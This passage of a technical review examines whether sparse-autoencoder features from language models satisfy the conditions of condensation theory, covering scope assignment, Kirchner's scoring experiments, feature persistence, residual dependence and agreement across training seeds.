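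Directions from one domain rarely worked for edits in another, so there is no sign of a general mechanism for finding an item's parent. The experiments also did not test effects from parent to child, for example by removing the "animal" component from the activation for "labrador" and checking whether the network still predicts that labradors breathe.

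## Do learned features fit a model indexed by subsets?

Condensation describes data with one latent for each subset of the observed variables. The features that researchers extract from neural networks may or may not behave like such latents. The conditions for nearly unique latents in *Research directions in condensation* suggest four tests:

1. Each feature has a definite scope.
2. A small part of that scope is enough to read a shared feature.
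3. Given the shared features, what remains of each observed variable is independent of the others.
4. Separately trained models find the same features at the same scopes.

Two models that meet the first three conditions should agree. If two models disagree, at least one of them fails an earlier test or the comparison defines agreement too narrowly.

### Three rules for assigning a scope

A sparse autoencoder gives each feature a direction and an activation, but the researcher has to supply the scope. Kirchner tried to assign scopes in *Elementary condensation*. A linear probe recovers the topic every time from a four-layer language model trained on the three-token data, but the scope of the topic feature depends on the rule used to assign it.

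| Tokens in the scope | Scope of the topic feature |
|---|---|
| Those the activation depends on | {1,2,3}, as for every other feature at the last token |
| Those that have mutual information with the feature | {1,2,3} |
| Those whose prediction gets worse without the feature | {2,3} |

The last rule, attribution, leaves out the first token because a language model predicts each token from the ones before it. When the model predicts the first token, it has no information about the topic yet, so deleting the topic feature makes no difference. This placement scores worse under condensation than {1,2,3}. Kirchner thinks mutual information suits condensation, which is a theory of data, because it finds the tokens that a feature is about, whereas attribution finds the predictions that a feature affects, which is what matters for the model's behaviour.

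Mutual information can still give a private feature the wrong scope. For example, it assigns the detector for "cat" at the third token to all three tokens. Conditioning on the topic removes the detector's mutual information with the other two tokens, so conditional mutual information would give the correct scope, {3}. That would require finding the shared features first, but Kirchner assigns each feature's scope separately.

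Longer texts seldom have sharp boundaries between the tokens a feature concerns and the rest. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) measured how long a feature's signal lasts in Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. For example, if the dot product of the activation with a feature's direction is 1 on average, 5 when the feature fires and 2 ten tokens later, a quarter of the increase remains after ten tokens. The signal faded much faster for some features than for others. It also lasted longer in real documents than in texts assembled from unrelated sentences, so part of it must come from the document as a whole.

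They then trained an autoencoder that learns a rate of decay for each feature. The feature's state at token t is

h(t) = λh(t − 1) + (1 − λ)a(t)

where a(t) is its activation on that token and λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9, the effect of one activation halves in about 7 tokens, and with λ = 0.99, in about 69. Most features decayed quickly, a few decayed slowly, and there was no natural dividing line. The signal also starts wherever the feature happens to fire. One document may introduce its subject at token 5 and another at token 90, so no fixed set of positions describes the feature's scope in both.

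### Scoring features from real networks

Kirchner's main experiment tests whether features with assigned scopes make text cheaper to describe. It has five steps:

1. Run 50,000 short windows of text through a language model and record the activation at the last token, by which point the model has read the whole window.
2. Extract a few hundred features with a sparse autoencoder, and as many with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. Random directions serve as a control.
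3. Turn each feature into a yes-or-no latent that is on for a chosen percentage of windows, those with the highest activations.
4. Assign scopes by mutual information and keep the most informative latents.
5. Compute the condensation score and compare it with the score for storing each raw token separately.

The raw tokens also stay in every model at their own scopes, so the reconstruction rule always holds. Kirchner tried many percentages in the third step and reported each method's best score.

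| Data | Information shared between positions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planted example | Seven yes-or-no latents | Autoencoder best, 86% of the way to the ideal score |
| Openings of children's stories | Stock phrases | Autoencoder best, then principal components |
| Repeated word | One of 50 words | Principal components best |
| Random windows of web text | Little at fixed positions | No method helps |
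| Templates filled independently | None | No method helps |
| Two-digit addition | A carry that GPT-2 does not compute | No method helps |

The planted example has eight tokens and a binary tree of seven latents, with one for all eight tokens, one for each half and one for each neighbouring pair. Each latent is on 15% of the time. The seven latents share six dimensions, so their signals overlap. The autoencoder scored best when its features were on for 15% of the windows, although Kirchner had not supplied this figure. This is a favourable case, because sparse autoencoders are designed to find rare yes-or-no latents.

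The story openings are eight-word windows from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The autoencoder's top feature fires on "once upon a time there was a", so it provides information about the whole window. The top principal component indicates only whether the last word is a function word. The methods ranked in the same order for a small four-layer model and GPT-2 small, but the differences were smaller than in the planted example.

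### One variable in fifty pieces

In the repeated-word task, GPT-2 small reads five random words, then the first word again, and should predict the second word. It does so 75% of the time. The ideal shared latent is the identity of the repeated word, which has scope {1,6}. The words come from a pool of 50, so the latent's entropy is log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits.

Kirchner gave each method four yes-or-no latents. The autoencoder's latents detected single words, such as "gym" and "pen", and each was on for about 2% of the windows. Four such detectors carry only about 0.56 bits, because usually none of them is on. The principal components made vaguer distinctions, each on for about 20% of the windows, and four independent latents of this kind can carry up to 2.9 bits. With a pool of eight words, four detectors would carry 2 of the 3 bits. The principal components' lead did shrink when Kirchner used the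 smaller pool.

One objection is that fifty latents would have given the autoencoder a detector for every word. Kirchner accepts that this might help, but prefers to describe the result as feature splitting, in which one variable becomes many features with the same scope. If that is right, known families of split features should share a scope, and merging them should improve the score. No one has tested this prediction on a large dictionary.

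The prediction about the score depends on whether we count the detectors separately or jointly. Fifty detectors have about 0.14 bits of entropy each, which add up to 7.1 bits, while the word itself has 5.6 bits. But only one detector is on at a time, so their joint entropy is also 5.6 bits. Since condensation counts latents with the same scope as one, splitting the word into a complete set of detectors adds nothing to the score, and only an incomplete set does worse. A shared scope also doesn't prove that a variable has been split, because a text's topic and its language can affect the same tokens without being parts of one variable.

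### How much the scores show

On the three datasets where no method should help, or where little information is shared between fixed positions, every method came within about 0.1 bits of the raw tokens. Web text is one of these because the word that reveals the topic can be anywhere in a random 12-token window, so no particular pair of positions shares much information. Ordinary writing may still have shared latents. Story openings work better because similar content appears at the same positions in each story.

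Using mutual information both to assign scopes and to judge features could seem circular, since features that are informative about many tokens score higher. Kirchner replies that the autoencoder did worse than the principal components on the repeated word, even though its features had at least as much mutual information. The score therefore also depends on whether a method's features have the right form for the shared latent.

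Several of Kirchner's choices are hard to justify. Turning activations into yes-or-no latents discards most of their information, and Kirchner used mutual information mainly because it worked on the small example. The size of the savings depends on how the queries are weighted, though the methods ranked in the same order under every setting Kirchner tried. The procedure may not extend to much larger windows, because there would soon be too many scopes to check. Most importantly, Kirchner did not test condensation's main claim, that two models with good scores agree on their latents.

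### Reading shared information from one passage

The activation at the hundredth token contains information from the previous 99 tokens, so finding a topic feature there does not show that a small part of the text reveals the topic. A fair test has to limit the network's input to that small part.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, did this with neighbouring passages of 32 to 512 tokens from the same document. The network, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, processed each passage separately. In their Cross-Chunk design, the autoencoder encoded the average activation of one passage to predict that of its neighbour. It did nearly as well as a non-sparse network with the same input, so the sparse features kept most of the information that helps predict the neighbour. The comparison doesn't show how much of the neighbour's average activation is predictable at all.

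A retrieval test is easier to interpret. For passages with few words in common, the Cross-Chunk features placed the correct neighbour among the top five candidates 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best autoencoder trained on single tokens. That autoencoder used the design from *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which reserves some features for high-level information and trains them to stay similar on adjacent tokens. One passage therefore contains a good deal of information about what it shares with the next, but not enough to pass the second test, which requires part of a scope to determine the latent almost completely.

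A single token may often give too little evidence to infer a latent. The slowest features in the autoencoder by Luo and colleagues, which add up evidence over many tokens, predicted a text's current subject nearly as well as features chosen using subject labels. Almost perfect condensation allows for this because its conditions let a latent depend on more than a few observations, as with the unknown bias of a coin.

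### What the features leave behind

The third test is whether any dependence remains that the shared features do not explain. Luo and colleagues looked for it in the reconstruction errors of standard autoencoders. They added the features active a few tokens earlier to the reconstruction of the current token, with a fitted weight for each feature. This reduced the error on new text, though the benefit shrank as the distance between the tokens grew. Earlier features from shuffled documents did not reduce the error.

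The residual from encoding each token is therefore not private to that token. The fitted weights were mostly positive, so features tended to contribute again in their original directions. The limit on the number of active features may explain this. A fading feature may drop out of the autoencoder's code while its direction is still present in the network's activation. In that case, the failure would come from the autoencoder, not the network.

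Autoencoders can also create dependence by mixing latents. *Sparse but Wrong* describes a synthetic test in which one true feature was correlated with four others. The autoencoder's features for the other four included part of the first feature's direction when the correlation was positive, and part of its opposite when the correlation was negative. The autoencoder did not mix the features when they were uncorrelated. A dictionary can therefore fail the third test even when the data's true latents would pass it.

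Kirchner's score rises both when latents depend on each other and when their values are uncertain, so it does not isolate this problem. A direct test would measure the mutual information between features with different scopes, given all the features above them. That is difficult with thousands of features, most of which are rarely active.

### Agreement between training runs

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations can start from different random weights, set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared two such autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, for one layer of Pythia 160M. They paired the features one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave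 it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

Only 42% of features met this standard, and only 30% did in a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's features had no match in any of the others. Larger dictionaries and more active features reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Many unmatched features were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10.

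In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 to estimate how often each feature reappears. They call a feature stable if at least 95% of the other runs contain a match, and unstable if at most 5% do. All the autoencoders in the table have 16,384 features. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

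| Autoencoder | Active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features also tended to respond to the surface of the text. Substrings were mentioned in 38.9% of their automatic explanations, compared with 11.3% for stable features. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the training on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stability disappeared. Recurrence therefore depends on what the network has learned. Language models could still write convincing explanations of the random network's features, so readable explanations do not depend on that learning.

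The unstable features also had structure. Together they occupied a smaller part of the activation space than the stable ones, and the main directions of that part were similar across seeds. The same pattern appeared in a synthetic test where 20 of 100 true features lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the plane but learned different directions within it, so the learned features reappeared only about 25% of the time. In GPT-2, however, the unstable features had an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space. Two subspaces that large overlap considerably by chance, so the similarity across seeds is weaker evidence of shared structure than agreement on a plane would be.

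Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that feature stability can depend heavily on how many features are active at a time. With three seeds on Pythia-70m, 64% of features were stable when 64 were active, 56% when 128 were, and 3% when 256 were. Features in crowded regions also tended to be more stable than isolated ones. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the one more similar to its ten nearest neighbours was the stable one about 82% of the time. They had expected isolated features to recur most often, because a crowded region leaves more freedom to choose directions.

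These percentages come from different definitions and models, so they don't form a single trend. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both average similarity and the share of matching features, and the two can differ greatly. If half the features match perfectly and the rest have a similarity of 0.2, the average is 0.6 and half count as shared. If every feature has a similarity of 0.6, the average is the same but none count as shared. *Position* (2025) proposes an average of this kind for comparing runs.

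### What the theorem predicts

Poor agreement between seeds does not refute the agreement theorem. The theorem gives a useful prediction only for models with good condensation scores. Sparse autoencoders do not minimise this score, and these studies did not calculate it.

The theorem also concerns the information that features carry, whereas the seed studies mostly compare the features' directions. Suppose a shared latent is one of eight words. One model has a detector for each word, while another has three yes-or-no features that together identify the word, each on for a different half of the eight. No feature in one model has a counterpart in the other, so a feature-by-feature comparison would find no agreement. The two sets still agree perfectly by the theorem's standard, because each completely determines the other.

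Some of the evidence comes closer to what the theorem requires. Lim and colleagues checked whether matched stable features fire on the same tokens, and found a median correlation of 0.90 with 64 or 128 active features. The second-best match had almost no correlation, so the matched features seem to carry much the same information. Activations have to be checked separately because, as *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns, they can vary between runs even when the dictionaries are fairly stable. Eisenstat describes a weaker kind of agreement for latents whose scopes are not well separated, where a few latents in one model determine one in the other. The similar subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found are also compatible with this weaker agreement, but a subspace has no scope until someone assigns it one.

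Agreement between autoencoders can also come from a shared bias. If absorption lowers the sparsity penalty, two autoencoders may both learn a first-letter feature that misses the word "short". In the table of training methods, the ReLU autoencoder was the most stable but reconstructed the activations worst. All three seed studies kept the training data in the same order across seeds, which Lim and colleagues think makes features easier to match.

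Testing the theorem would require scopes and scores for two dictionaries, and then an estimate of the uncertainty about one dictionary's latents given the other's. Kirchner suggested starting with two autoencoders that differ only in their seeds. Until someone does this, the fourth test is partly answered for features alone but unanswered for features together with their scopes.

### Changing the observed variables

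All four answers depend on what counts as an observed variable. Wang and colleagues changed the unit from tokens to passages, keeping the network, layer, text and dictionary size the same. They compared a BatchTopK autoencoder trained on tokens with one trained to reconstruct passage averages, taking 1,000 random features from each. The share of features that responded to a consistent concept, without relying on a fixed phrase or other surface pattern, was 17.2% for the token autoencoder and 34.8% for the passage autoencoder.

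Averaging favours broad features because it dilutes local ones. A topic signal of strength 1 on all 100 tokens of a passage averages 1, but a word detector with the same strength on only one token averages 0.01. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) uses this effect to find high-level features in dialogue by averaging over each speaker's turn. The broad features may well exist in the network, but the choice of span to average over affects how much of the dictionary they fill.

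Syntactic units would suit sentences better than fixed positions, since the subject of a sentence can be its first word or its tenth. Kirchner suggests scoring only phrases and clauses, which would also make the calculation feasible. A 50-word sentence has more than 10^15 possible scopes, but a binary parse tree for it has only 99 nodes. But the restriction would exclude some real latents, such as the repeated word, whose scope {1,6} does not form a phrase.

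The choice of observed variables can determine whether a shared latent is worth storing. In *Condensation and relevance*, Demski considers the version of condensation that measures the length of written strings instead of entropy. Recording a single coin flip takes at least one binary digit, however biased the coin, so knowing the bias saves nothing. If each observed variable is a long run of flips, knowing the bias shortens the record of every run, so it becomes worthwhile to store the bias once.

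If the observed variables are whole models, the scopes come from a crosscoder's decoder norms and include the labelling errors caused by its penalty. If they are documents or text windows, a feature's scope is its support, the set of documents or windows where it is active, as in a topic model. Kirchner's prediction about split features does not hold in this second case. The detectors for "gym" and "pen" share the scope {1,6} when the observed variables are token positions, but their scopes are disjoint when the variables are whole windows, because the repeated word in a window is never both "gym" and "pen".
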